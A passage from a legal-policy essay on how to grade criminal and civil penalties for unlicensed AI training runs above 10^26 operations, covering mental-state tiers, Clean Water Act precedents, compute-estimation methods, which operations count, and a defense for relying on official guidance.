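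American courts presume that Congress wants prosecutors to prove knowledge, as in *Staples*, the machine gun case. An express defense would also help overcome that presumption. A defense for careful developers would make little sense if prosecutors already had to prove that the developer knew its total, so including one would be strong evidence that Congress meant to drop that requirement.

### The four test cases and a faulty meter

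The *defiant developer* is guilty, since it took no care to avoid a violation that it had chosen to commit.

The *unaware developer* is also guilty, because it knew its total and was mistaken only about the law. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *La Souveraine, Compagnie d'assurance générale v. Autorité des marchés financiers* (2013), the majority held that even a reasonable mistake of law is no defense to a strict liability offense, unless an official caused the mistake. A legislature could soften this rule for newcomers, but the trading firm would still have to explain why it never consulted a lawyer.

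The *miscalculating developer* is probably guilty, because testing the chips or keeping a running count would have revealed the error in time. Its margin and the second engineer's check should reduce its sentence.

The *unmeasuring developer* has no defense, because refusing to count is not due diligence. Prosecutors would not have to prove willful blindness, though the deleted logs could still make the total hard to prove.

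All four verdicts are the same as under absolute liability. The defense changes the result for a careful developer that crossed the threshold only because its meter was faulty. That developer is acquitted if it can show that it had tested the meter and had no reason to doubt the reading.

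## The case for several offenses graded by mental state

A single offense has a single maximum sentence, so a limit that is fair to a developer that miscalculates is too low for one that defies the law. A legislature can avoid this problem by attaching a civil penalty to any unlicensed training run above the threshold, whatever the developer knew, and adding separate crimes with rising penalties for negligence, knowledge and willfulness.

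### The Clean Water Act

The U.S. Clean Water Act is a useful precedent because it is also built around permits. A factory may not discharge pollutants into protected waters without a permit or in breach of its terms. The original 1972 act punished anyone who "willfully or negligently" broke these rules with up to a year in prison for a first offense. Deliberate and careless polluters therefore faced the same maximum until Congress created separate offenses for them in 1987.

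| Violation | What the government must prove about the defendant | Maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | Nothing about state of mind | $25,000 a day for each violation, which inflation adjustments have raised above $60,000 |
| Negligent | Carelessness | 1 year in prison and $25,000 a day |
| Knowing | Knowledge of the relevant facts | 3 years and $50,000 a day |
| Knowing endangerment | A knowing violation, and knowledge that it put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 15 years and $250,000, or $1 million for an organization |

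A second conviction doubles the maximum fine and prison term for each crime. Congress also wrote the responsible corporate officer doctrine into the criminal provisions.

*United States v. Hanousek* (1999) shows how little fault the negligence offense can require. Edward Hanousek supervised a rock-quarrying project for a railroad in Alaska. While he was off duty, a contractor's backhoe operator struck an unprotected pipeline, spilling heating oil into the Skagway River. Hanousek received six months in prison for failing to ensure that the pipeline was protected. The Ninth Circuit held that ordinary negligence was enough, although the Model Penal Code would require a gross deviation from normal care. Drafters of an AI law should specify which standard they mean, because an ordinary lapse in checking a compute estimate could otherwise send an engineer's manager to prison.

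The most serious Clean Water Act offense requires the defendant to know that someone is in imminent danger. A developer usually can't know that about a model that doesn't exist yet, so for unlicensed training, deliberate defiance of the licensing law is a more practical test for the longest prison sentences.

### Prison for defying an order

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have regulated the release of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it wouldn't have required a license to train them. Developers would have had to test a model and notify a new office in the Commerce Department before releasing it. The office could then have reviewed the model and prohibited its release.

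In AGORA's copy of the bill, the penalty clauses created two levels of liability. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to 10 years in prison. Failing to comply with any provision carried a civil fine of up to $1 million a day, with no mental state required. The maximum civil fine was the same for releasing a prohibited model as for failing to report the location of a large data center. The bill expired with that Congress.

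The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act uses a similar structure for emergency orders, which could stop a developer from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A person who willfully violated one, or willfully directed someone else to do so, could receive 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Breaches of the act's ordinary reporting and auditing duties would carry only civil penalties.

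Reserving prison for people who defy an order makes the mental state much easier to prove. The government has identified the model and told the developer what it may not do, so the developer can hardly claim to have misunderstood a general rule. But nobody can commit the crime until an official has acted. Under S.5616, the office could prohibit a model only after a review, which began with the developer's own notice. A company that released a model without giving notice would have faced daily fines but no prison term. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order without waiting for the developer to file anything, but would still have to find out about a secret training run before it ended.

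### The misdemeanor of never applying

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a bill in April 2024 that came closer to the model offense. Its announcement, *Release* (2024), listed criminal liability among the main provisions. *RTFB*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, went through the bill section by section. The bill would have required developers of "high-concern" systems to get separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and deployment.

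According to Mowshowitz, a developer that trained a model after officials refused a permit would have committed a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Knowingly breaking a permit's conditions or knowingly lying in an application would also have been a felony. But using or improving a frontier model without a permit would have been a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year.

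Mowshowitz objected that this gave developers a reason not to ask for permission, since one that never asked would be treated far more leniently than one that asked, was refused and went ahead. He saw no reason for leniency toward a developer that knew it was improving a frontier model without a permit, though he thought merely using such a model was different.

His criticism is right about a developer that has already decided to train. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that officials will refuse a permit. Applying would then carry the same risk of turning its planned run into a felony with a ten-year minimum, whereas it would face at most a year if it trained without applying. The bill would therefore have given the most determined violators a reason not to apply.

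The idea behind the distinction is still sensible. A developer that was refused a license knows that it needs permission and that officials think the project is too dangerous, whereas one that never applied may not have heard of the law. But the bill based the distinction on the refusal rather than on what the developer knew. The defiant developer, which ignored its lawyers and never applied, would probably have committed only a misdemeanor. A better statute would make it a felony to train while knowing that the run needs a license, and would treat a refusal as strong evidence of that knowledge.

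The 2025 version appears to have moved away from this structure. The Center for AI Policy (2025) described permits for deployment, based on independent audits, and an exemption for developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. If developers no longer need a permit to train, the gap that Mowshowitz criticized disappears for training, although a similar gap could arise for deployment. The group's *Model Legislation* (2025) page lists civil liability reform among the bill's key policies and doesn't mention crimes. That suggests a change of emphasis, but the criminal offenses may remain, since a summary can leave out a penalty clause.

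### The case for civil penalties alone

Lawmakers have mostly relied on civil penalties so far. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025) puts California's penalty at $1 million per violation. A federal draft from June 2026 would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs mentioned only civil penalties and emergency powers when it announced the SAFE AI Act outline in November, but the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

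Enforcing the licensing rule through emergency orders and civil cases has advantages. If an unlicensed training run is dangerous, stopping it quickly matters more than convicting someone years later, and an emergency order can stop it without proof of what the developer knew. A civil case also requires less proof than a criminal one. Engineers may talk more freely to inspectors if a mistake can't lead to a criminal record, which matters especially in the first years of a licensing system, when the regulator is still learning how companies count compute.

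A civil system can also lead to prison indirectly. If a court orders a developer to stop training and its chief executive willfully disobeys, the judge can punish the executive for criminal contempt, which in practice is the only serious crime in the system.

That protection fails if nobody discovers the run in time to get an order. A company could finish training in secret, pay the fine when officials find out and keep what it learned. Civil penalties are probably enough for developers that are trying to comply, and they could be a reasonable first stage for a new law, but they are a weak response to a developer that deliberately defies it.

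### A four-tier schedule

A graded version of the model offense could combine civil penalties for every breach with prison for the more blameworthy ones. In the schedule below, the government would always have to prove the training, the total and the missing license.

| Tier | What else the government must prove | Maximum penalty | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | Nothing | Fine on the company | All four |
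| Negligent | A gross failure to take care over whether the run needed a license | 1 year in prison, and a fine | Miscalculating (a close case) |
| Knowing | The defendant knew it was training without a license, and knew the total would pass 10^26 or consciously disregarded a substantial risk that it would | 3 years, and a fine | Unaware and unmeasuring |
| Willful | The defendant knew that the run needed a license | 10 years, and a fine | Defiant, and perhaps unmeasuring |

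The one-year and three-year terms come from the Clean Water Act, and the ten-year term from the two federal bills. These terms are starting points, and a legislature would still have to consider what would deter developers. Any reduction for prompt self-reporting could apply within each tier.

The *defiant developer* belongs in the willful tier because its lawyers had explained the rule to it. It would belong there whether or not it had applied for a license and been refused, so this tier closes the gap in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill.

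The *unaware developer*, the trading firm, knew its total and that it had no license, so it falls in the knowing tier despite its ignorance of the law. Three years may still seem harsh for a firm that had never heard of the rule, but a judge could impose a fine alone. The firm also would not face the ten-year maximum meant for people who set out to break the law. A legislature could be more lenient by giving first-time violators a warning letter and a civil penalty, and prosecuting only firms that ignored the letter.

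The *miscalculating developer* is the hardest to classify. A jury might see its failure to keep a running count as gross negligence or, given the precautions it did take, as an ordinary mistake. An ordinary negligence standard would make the company guilty either way, but it would also expose managers to prison for a lapse like Hanousek's. It is better to require gross negligence and leave the doubtful cases to the civil tier.

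The *unmeasuring developer* belongs at least in the knowing tier, which is meant to include recklessness about the amount. If prosecutors could also prove willful blindness, the developer might fall in the willful tier.

A developer whose well-tested meter failed without warning would have committed no crime. It would still have breached the civil rule, but the law could let the regulator waive the fine and deal with the model separately.

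The civil fine needs a different formula from the usual daily rate, which would penalize faster training less. Suppose a run of 3×10^26 operations takes 120 days at a steady pace. It passes the 10^26 threshold after 40 days, so at $1 million a day the developer owes $80 million for the remaining 80. With twice as many chips, the developer would finish in 60 days and owe only $40 million for the same model. The law could instead treat the violation as continuing until the developer gets a license or deletes the model, or it could base the fine on the cost of the run.

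### Bargaining down to a lesser offense

Most federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and a graded statute gives both sides more to bargain over. Prosecutors could charge a chief executive with willful unlicensed training, then accept a plea to the negligence offense to avoid a long trial about compute estimates. If this happened regularly, courts would rarely impose the ten-year sentence.

The opposite danger is that people with a good defense plead guilty. An executive who thinks there is a 15 percent chance of conviction on the willful charge faces an expected sentence of up to a year and a half in prison. A plea to negligence limits the sentence to one year, so even someone who is likely to win at trial might take it.

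A plea to a low tier doesn't have to mean a small fine. When BP pleaded guilty over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, its only Clean Water Act count was the negligence misdemeanor, but it also pleaded guilty to 12 felonies under other laws and agreed to pay $4 billion. Federal law generally allows a criminal fine of up to twice the gain or loss from an offense, and an AI law could keep that rule for every criminal tier. It could also require a senior official to approve any plea that drops a willfulness charge, and require the company to admit the facts in public. These measures would help prevent lenient deals but do little for an executive who pleads guilty out of fear. The best protection for that executive is to reserve willfulness charges for cases with strong evidence, such as a lawyer's warning or a refused application.

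### Overlapping tiers

A single willful run can violate every tier. Some overlap is useful because jurors who doubt that a developer knew its total compute can convict it of negligence instead of acquitting it. But overlap also gives prosecutors considerable power over the possible sentence. In *United States v. Batchelder* (1979), the Supreme Court let them choose the harsher of two gun statutes that covered the same conduct, as long as they didn't discriminate against a class of defendants. An AI law should therefore allow only one criminal conviction for each run and define the tiers by facts that a jury can tell apart.

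The New York State Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, a bill, shows how grading offenses by mental state can go wrong. It would punish employees of a developer that released high-risk source code so widely that nobody could control its use. A willful release would be a class E felony, which carries up to four years in prison, and a negligent release would be a class A misdemeanor, which carries just under a year. But for some systems, including those that significantly affect stock trading, either kind of release would be a class C felony, which carries up to 15 years. A trading firm's engineer who negligently leaked code could therefore face a longer sentence than someone who willfully released a medical system's code.

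Another clause protects anyone who had no "explicit or implicit knowledge" of the risk or circumstances that caused the release. It could exempt many of the people the negligence offense is meant to punish, since they never noticed the risk. The four-tier schedule avoids both problems by keeping negligence out of the higher tiers and not requiring awareness for the lowest criminal tier.

### Heavy fines without a criminal trial

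The civil tier also has a fairness problem. A penalty of $10 million a day would reach $300 million in a month, which could destroy a small developer even though the government would not have to prove fault or meet the criminal standard of proof. A legislature might be tempted to raise civil fines because civil cases are easier to win.

American courts give legislatures a good deal of freedom to classify a penalty as civil. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), a case about an oil spill, the Supreme Court held that only the "clearest proof" would turn a penalty that Congress had labeled civil into a criminal one. Defendants facing civil penalties still have some protections. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the government sought civil penalties under the Clean Water Act from a property developer who had filled in wetlands, and the Court held that he had a right to a jury on liability but not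 on the amount of the penalty.

The Court went further in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), holding that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud was entitled to a jury and that the SEC couldn't impose them in its own hearings. S.5616 would have let a Commerce Department official issue the fines. The government could defend this by arguing that a new licensing duty falls within an exception for "public rights", because it has little in common with the fraud claims that courts have long heard. The FRONTIER Act is safer from this challenge because the Attorney General would sue in court to collect the $10 million daily penalty.

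A jury helps only if it has something important to decide. When the total is clear and the license is missing, strict civil liability leaves almost nothing to dispute except the size of the fine, which *Tull* lets a judge set. The statute should therefore cap the fine unless the government proves that the developer was at least careless. The cap would protect the developer with the faulty meter, while the defiant developer would face both a larger fine and a criminal trial.

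## Whether developers can know their training compute, and when they may rely on official guidance

Developers can usually estimate their total training compute with a short calculation based on the size of the model and the number of chips, both of which they choose. If they had no good way to find the total, it would be unfair to punish them for failing to notice that it would pass 10^26 operations. Deciding which operations legally count as training is harder, because a developer and a regulator can disagree about this even when they agree about everything that happened in the data center.

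### Two ways to estimate a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods. The architecture method works from the design of the model:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers split text. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. The formula is an approximation for large models that use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For those, a developer should enter only the parameters that each token uses, or the estimate will be too high.

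The hardware method works from the chips:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time*

Utilization is the percentage of peak speed that the chips reach on average. It is always below 100 percent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer plans a model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5×10^13 training tokens. The architecture method gives 9×10^25 operations. The developer rents 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations a second, and expects 40 percent utilization. Together the chips should perform about 7.9×10^18 operations a second and finish training in about 132 days.

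If utilization turns out to be 45 percent, a developer that stops after the planned number of tokens finishes in 117 days, and its total compute is still 9×10^25 operations. One that adds data to keep the chips busy for all 132 days reaches about 1.01×10^26 and commits the model offense in the last two days. Fixing the amount of data in advance is therefore much safer than fixing the length of the booking.

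Numerical precision is another source of error. Many AI chips can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic but leaves the 16-bit speed in its spreadsheet could report about half the true total.

### How much margin a developer needs

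The hardware estimate is a product, so errors in its parts multiply. A natural model for this is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. If the planned total is the median outcome and *s* is the standard deviation of that logarithm, the run crosses the threshold when the error is more than ln(10^26 ÷ planned total) ÷ *s* standard deviations above the median. For a plan of 9×10^25 and an *s* of 0.10, or a spread of roughly 10 percent, that is 1.05 standard deviations, which gives about a 15 percent chance of crossing.

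| Planned total | Chance of crossing, 10% spread | Chance of crossing, 20% spread |
|---|---|---|
| 9×10^25 | 15% | 30% |
| 8×10^25 | 1% | 13% |
| 7×10^25 | Under 0.1% | 4% |

(A normal distribution gives slightly lower figures at a 10 percent spread, such as 13 percent for the top row.)

None of these chances amounts to knowledge, though a jury might well consider a 30 percent chance reckless. The table also suggests that developers should improve their estimates before giving up a lot of compute. To bring the risk down to 1 percent, a developer with a 20 percent spread has to cut its plan to about 6.3×10^25, whereas one with a 10 percent spread can plan for 7.9×10^25.

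The spreads are assumptions, and the real figure probably varies a good deal between companies. For comparison, the Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's "best judgement", the result is accurate to within 30 percent. It allows this much error partly because a provider may have to estimate before training ends. Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

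Allowing a margin of error in an estimate does not raise the threshold. A developer that reports 9×10^25 with a 30 percent margin may have used 1.17×10^26, and nothing in the guidelines excuses a model that is over the threshold. An authority that copied the EU tolerance into a criminal licensing system would have to say plainly that the threshold is unchanged, or developers would argue that runs of up to 1.3×10^26 were lawful.

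### When a developer can know

The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after it "becomes known" that a model has met or will meet the compute threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a group of outside experts writing for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, tried to work out when that is. They divided a typical project into stages:

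| Stage | Timing | How well the developer knows the total |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the computing infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Very uncertain |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Still substantially uncertain |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Fairly well, from measured results |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | With high confidence |
| Training | Usually lasts 2–6 months | Can measure actual use |
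| After training | | With complete certainty |

The experts concluded that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main run that it would cross the threshold. They acknowledged that they had little evidence beyond limited public data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

This timetable suits a duty to notify better than a duty to get a license. If officials need three months to review an application, the developer must apply while its compute estimate is still rough. A developer that waits until it is sure will have to leave expensive chips idle or start without permission. The authority should accept applications that give a range of estimated compute, and developers whose range includes 10^26 should apply.

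Within days of starting a run, a developer can tell from a running count of the compute used whether the full booking will take it over the threshold. Any serious diligence program would include such a count.

### How accurate developers' records are

The Joint Research Centre's experts treat a developer's knowledge of a finished run as completely certain, but they also warn that the two estimation methods can differ by up to a factor of two and that no standard method works for every kind of model. Both claims can be true because a developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, but may be unsure how to convert chip-hours into operations and which operations to count.

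The experts recommended making providers report both estimates, but they would treat a mismatch as evidence of a violation only if the estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. This test might catch a developer that hides most of a run, but it would not help in a criminal case about whether the total was 9×10^25 or 1.1×10^26, which would depend on detailed logs.

Nobody appears to have published a study that checks developers' compute records against an independent measurement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it compares rely on companies' self-reported figures and have no technical way to verify them. Claims that developers know their totals precisely are therefore plausible but untested. A licensing authority could test them by auditing a few finished runs and publishing the typical differences among the company's forecast, its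 final figure and the auditor's figure.

### Which operations count

The model offense counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as California's definition does. This leaves many questions about what to count unanswered. The Commission's guidelines are more detailed, although they concern the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and would not bind a court elsewhere. Their general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

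| Use of compute | Commission's guidelines | Model offense |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates to the model count; the list doesn't mention generating trial answers | Counts, but possibly only the updates |
| Making synthetic data | Counts unless the data is publicly accessible | Unclear |
| Failed experiments | Excluded if people only learned lessons from them | Unclear |
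| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Excluded | Unclear |
| Testing the finished model | Excluded | Probably excluded |

Reinforcement learning is probably the most important gap. The model writes many trial answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the better ones. Writing the answers takes a lot of compute but does not itself change any parameters.

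Suppose the developer in the worked example stops at 9×10^25 operations and then starts reinforcement learning. The model generates 4×10^12 tokens of trial answers, at two operations per parameter for each token, which takes 8×10^24 operations. The developer then trains on the best quarter of those answers, which takes another 6×10^24. If only training counts, the total is 9.6×10^25 and the developer has obeyed the law. If generating the answers also counts, the total is 1.04×10^26, which is over the limit. A developer can therefore have perfect records of its computation and still not know whether it has committed a crime.

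*Synthetic data*, training material that a model generated, raises the same question. Under the guidelines, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The Joint Research Centre's experts preferred to count only compute that directly changes the parameters of the released model, which would mostly exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. Their rule is easier to apply, but it would let a developer shift a growing share of the work to steps that aren't counted.

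Whether compute from *failed runs* counts depends on what failed. The guidelines exclude exploratory research whose only benefit is what people learn from it. But large runs also go wrong partway through, and engineers then resume from an earlier saved copy. If the worked run lost a week this way, the chips would have performed about 4.8×10^24 operations whose results were not used in the finished model. The guidelines require providers to count compute that contributes directly to updating the model, which could be read to include or exclude updates that engineers later discarded. For a criminal law, excluding that compute seems right as long as the developer can show from its logs that it discarded the updates.

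Fine-tuning clearly counts under the model offense, however small it is. A company that released a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and spent 2×10^24 a month updating it would cross the threshold in the sixth month. Other proposals ignore small additions. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggested that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, because they found that performance improved by a statistically significant amount at about that level. Under that rule, the monthly updates would not count for a while, but a developer could also reach almost 1.035×10^26 without a license.

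A company that modifies another developer's model may not know how much compute was used to train it. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission generally treats such a company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the guidelines supply fallback figures for companies that can't determine the original amount. The model offense has no such rule. A fair version would let a company rely on the original developer's published total unless the company had reason to doubt that figure.

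*Distillation* trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which can produce strong abilities with far less compute. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the existing model, but a developer that copies that model's parameters and continues training them must include it. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended adjusting for compute savings of up to about tenfold when developers reuse models. This adjustment would be a poor basis for a criminal charge, though it might make sense for deciding which models need a safety test. A run of 2×10^25 operations could become a crime because of an expert's estimate of how much compute the developer had saved.

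Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* that New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model, while California's act doesn't address distillation. New York amended its act in March 2026, so a developer relying on a summary of the original text could easily apply the wrong definition.

Training methods change too quickly for a legislature to settle all of these questions in advance. It will have to let an agency publish counting rules, and some of those rules will turn out to be wrong.

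### Official guidance as a defense

Suppose the licensing authority announces that trial answers in reinforcement learning do not count. A developer relies on this and stops training at 9.6×10^25 by its own count. A court later decides that they do count, which puts the total at 1.04×10^26. Ignorance of the law is traditionally no excuse, but the U.S. Supreme Court has refused to let the government convict people for doing what officials had told them they could do.

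The principle comes from *Raley v. Ohio* (1959). A state commission investigating alleged subversion led witnesses to believe they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. But an Ohio immunity law had removed that privilege, and the state prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court reversed convictions for refusals the commission had appeared to permit, calling this an "indefensible sort of entrapment".

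In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the police chief of Baton Rouge let civil rights demonstrators gather across the street from a courthouse, about 100 feet from its steps. Prosecutors then charged their leader, B. Elton Cox, with picketing "near" a courthouse. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, reasoning that a word like "near" needs some interpretation on the spot, which is very different from permitting robbery or murder. An AI licensing authority could similarly interpret the vague phrase "other material modification". A letter telling a favored company that it could train with 5×10^26 operations without a license would be much harder to defend as an interpretation.

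*United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973) is the closest precedent because it concerned a permit. The company had discharged industrial waste into the Monongahela River without one, in breach of an 1899 law. For years, the Army Corps of Engineers had published regulations that treated the law as covering only waste that interfered with navigation. The Supreme Court held that the law covered the company's waste too, but that the company could argue that the regulations had misled it. It left the trial court to decide whether the company had relied on them and whether that reliance was reasonable.

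Section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code makes this principle a defense. It protects a person who reasonably relies on an official statement of the law that later proves invalid or wrong. The statement must appear in a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or grant of permission, or an official interpretation by the body responsible for interpreting, administering or enforcing the law. The defendant must prove the defense on the balance of probabilities.

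### Who must have spoken, and how clearly

The Ninth Circuit set out the federal requirements for a defense based on official advice in a gun case, *United States v. Batterjee* (2004). An official with authority to give the advice, who knew all the relevant facts, must have affirmatively told the defendant that the conduct was lawful. The defendant must also have reasonably relied on that advice.

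Relying on one government's advice is usually no defense to a charge brought by another. In *United States v. Etheridge* (1991), the Fourth Circuit upheld the federal gun conviction of a man who said that a state judge had told him he could hunt with a gun. A developer facing a federal charge would have the same difficulty if it had relied on California officials, and more if it had relied on the European Commission. The definitions of training compute in these jurisdictions overlap enough to make this a real danger.

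Developers have even weaker grounds for relying on advice from a private company. The Ninth Circuit has treated federally licensed gun dealers as speaking for the government, but other appeals courts have refused to. If an AI law required cloud companies to collect compute estimates from their customers, a customer might claim that the cloud company had approved its estimate. The statute should state that only the licensing authority can give that approval.

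The advice must also address whether the developer's conduct is lawful. A statement that the authority "does not expect to pursue minor miscounts" describes enforcement policy and doesn't make miscounts lawful. A developer that sends the authority a description of its method of counting compute and gets no reply has no official interpretation to rely on, so the law should set a deadline for officials to reply.

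Courts treat reliance on official advice as reasonable if a person who sincerely wanted to obey the law would have accepted the advice without checking further. They can expect more of a frontier developer than of a protester talking to a police chief, because the developer has lawyers and engineers who can spot a mistake in an official letter.

### Good-faith clauses

Some statutes expressly protect people who rely on official guidance. The Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 shields employers from liability and punishment under federal minimum-wage and overtime law if they prove that they relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, and complied with it. The protection holds even if the agency later withdraws the interpretation. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), which arose after the Labor Department changed its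 position on overtime for mortgage-loan officers, the Supreme Court cited this clause as one way Congress protects people from such reversals.

The Securities Act of 1933 has a similar clause for acts that conform in good faith to a rule or regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it doesn't mention interpretations or letters from the agency's staff. The wage law is the better model for compute, because many questions about how to count it will be too detailed for a formal regulation.

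California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large frontier developers to make such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer doesn't need to have consulted official guidance, but its honest belief must also have been reasonable.

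The exception was a late compromise. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists it among amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Elsewhere, *SB 53* uses different wording. An employee who reports a danger to the authorities needs "reasonable cause to believe" it exists, while one who uses the company's anonymous internal channel needs only a good-faith belief.

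SB 53's exception would do little for a developer that miscounted its compute, because it covers misleading statements. A company that wrongly concluded it was below 10^26 operations would mostly have failed to act, for instance by not publishing a framework. A legislature could extend the exception's wording to the model offense and excuse any crossing of the threshold that resulted from a reasonable, good-faith count. That would protect developers even when the authority had issued no guidance, but it would encourage defendants to hire experts to testify that their methods were reasonable. A clause tied to official guidance gives juries a definite standard to compare with the developer's conduct.

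### Old guidance, staff advice and selective reading

Official guidance can go out of date. The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, and the copy of its page available in August 2026 showed no revision (European Commission), although the guidelines allow for amendment or withdrawal. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Joint Research Centre's experts had suggested raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

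A developer should not be able to rely on a document it knows the authority has replaced. But a rule change that took effect immediately could make a lawful training run criminal partway through. Ordinary changes to the counting rules should take effect six months after publication, which would give most runs time to finish. A longer period would encourage developers to rush to start runs before the deadline.

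Draft guidance is a poor basis for compliance because it can change before it is final. In April 2025 the EU's AI Office consulted the public on a preliminary version of the guidelines, reproduced by Open Future (2025), which warned that it did not prejudge the Commission's decision. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* records that the compute threshold for treating a model as general-purpose then rose tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^23. The increase relieved small developers of duties they might have expected, but a decrease would have imposed unexpected duties on developers who had relied on the draft to stay below the threshold.

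Other guidance is official but not binding. The Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the guidelines as "not legally binding" but says they reflect the Commission's interpretation and "will guide enforcement". Under the Model Penal Code's approach, developers should be able to rely on them, since the defense exists for official interpretations that turn out to be wrong. It is less clear whether developers may rely on a frequently-asked-questions page. The AI Office has published one on compute thresholds, compiled partly from questions at webinars, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A developer could reasonably rely on a clear answer there if nothing more formal contradicted it.

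Conversations with staff are riskier to rely on, and they will happen often. The AI Office encourages providers to cooperate informally with it while training their models. An engineer might ask on a call whether trial answers count and hear "probably not". In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a civil case about Medicare payments, the Supreme Court found it unreasonable for a health care provider to rely on a government contractor's advice, partly because the advice was only oral. Cox's demonstrators also relied on oral advice, but they could hardly have waited for a letter, whereas a developer planning a run has weeks to ask for one. An authority could help by confirming important calls in writing.

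The most tempting way to abuse guidance is to read it selectively. The Commission excludes the compute for training "auxiliary" models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning. A company might label a large part of its main project auxiliary and ignore the general rule that everything contributing to the model's capabilities counts. Or it might get 9.2×10^25 from the architecture method and 1.15×10^26 from the hardware method, and keep only the lower figure. The guidelines let a company choose its method, but if it has both results, it can't honestly treat the lower one as its best judgment without a reason.

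American courts rarely excuse people who misread the law on their own. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), a federal prison guard carried a pistol in New York because he believed a state exemption for peace officers covered him. New York's highest court upheld his conviction by four votes to three because he had misunderstood a valid statute. The three dissenting judges thought his reading was reasonable enough to deserve a defense, and the fact that lower-court judges in the same case had also disagreed about the exemption's meaning supports their view. If an authority answered developers' questions in writing, fewer developers would have to rely on their own reading of the law.

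### A reliance clause for the model offense

A legislature could add the following defense:

1. A person does not commit the model offense if the total exceeded 10^26 operations only because, in deciding which operations to count, the person relied on a written statement by the licensing authority.
2. The authority must have published the statement, or addressed it to the person after receiving an accurate and complete description of the planned run.
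3. The person must have relied on the statement before performing the operations in dispute. The reliance must have been reasonable in light of all the authority's current guidance.
4. The defense still applies if a court later rejects the statement. It ends when a change in the guidance takes effect, or seven days after the authority notifies the person in writing that the statement is wrong.
5. The defense does not cover mistakes about how many operations took place.
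6. The person must prove the defense on the balance of probabilities.

The seven-day limit is short because large runs accumulate operations quickly. In 30 days, the run in the worked example performs about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A week is long enough to save the partly trained model and stop the run.

Placing the burden of proof on the defendant is less troubling here than for due diligence, because the main evidence is a document that the authority wrote. The developer only has to produce it and show that its engineers followed it. The authority should publish the substance of each letter, without trade secrets, so that every developer can use the same interpretation and well-connected companies don't get private favors.

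The fifth paragraph excludes ordinary miscalculations from the defense. The miscalculating developer knew which operations counted but was wrong about how fast its chips would run, so it could not use the clause. The result would be different if the authority had published a default utilization figure and told developers to use it instead of measurements. The authority should not do this, because a developer following that instruction would have a strong argument that the authority caused its mistake.

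## Whether developers can escape by not measuring

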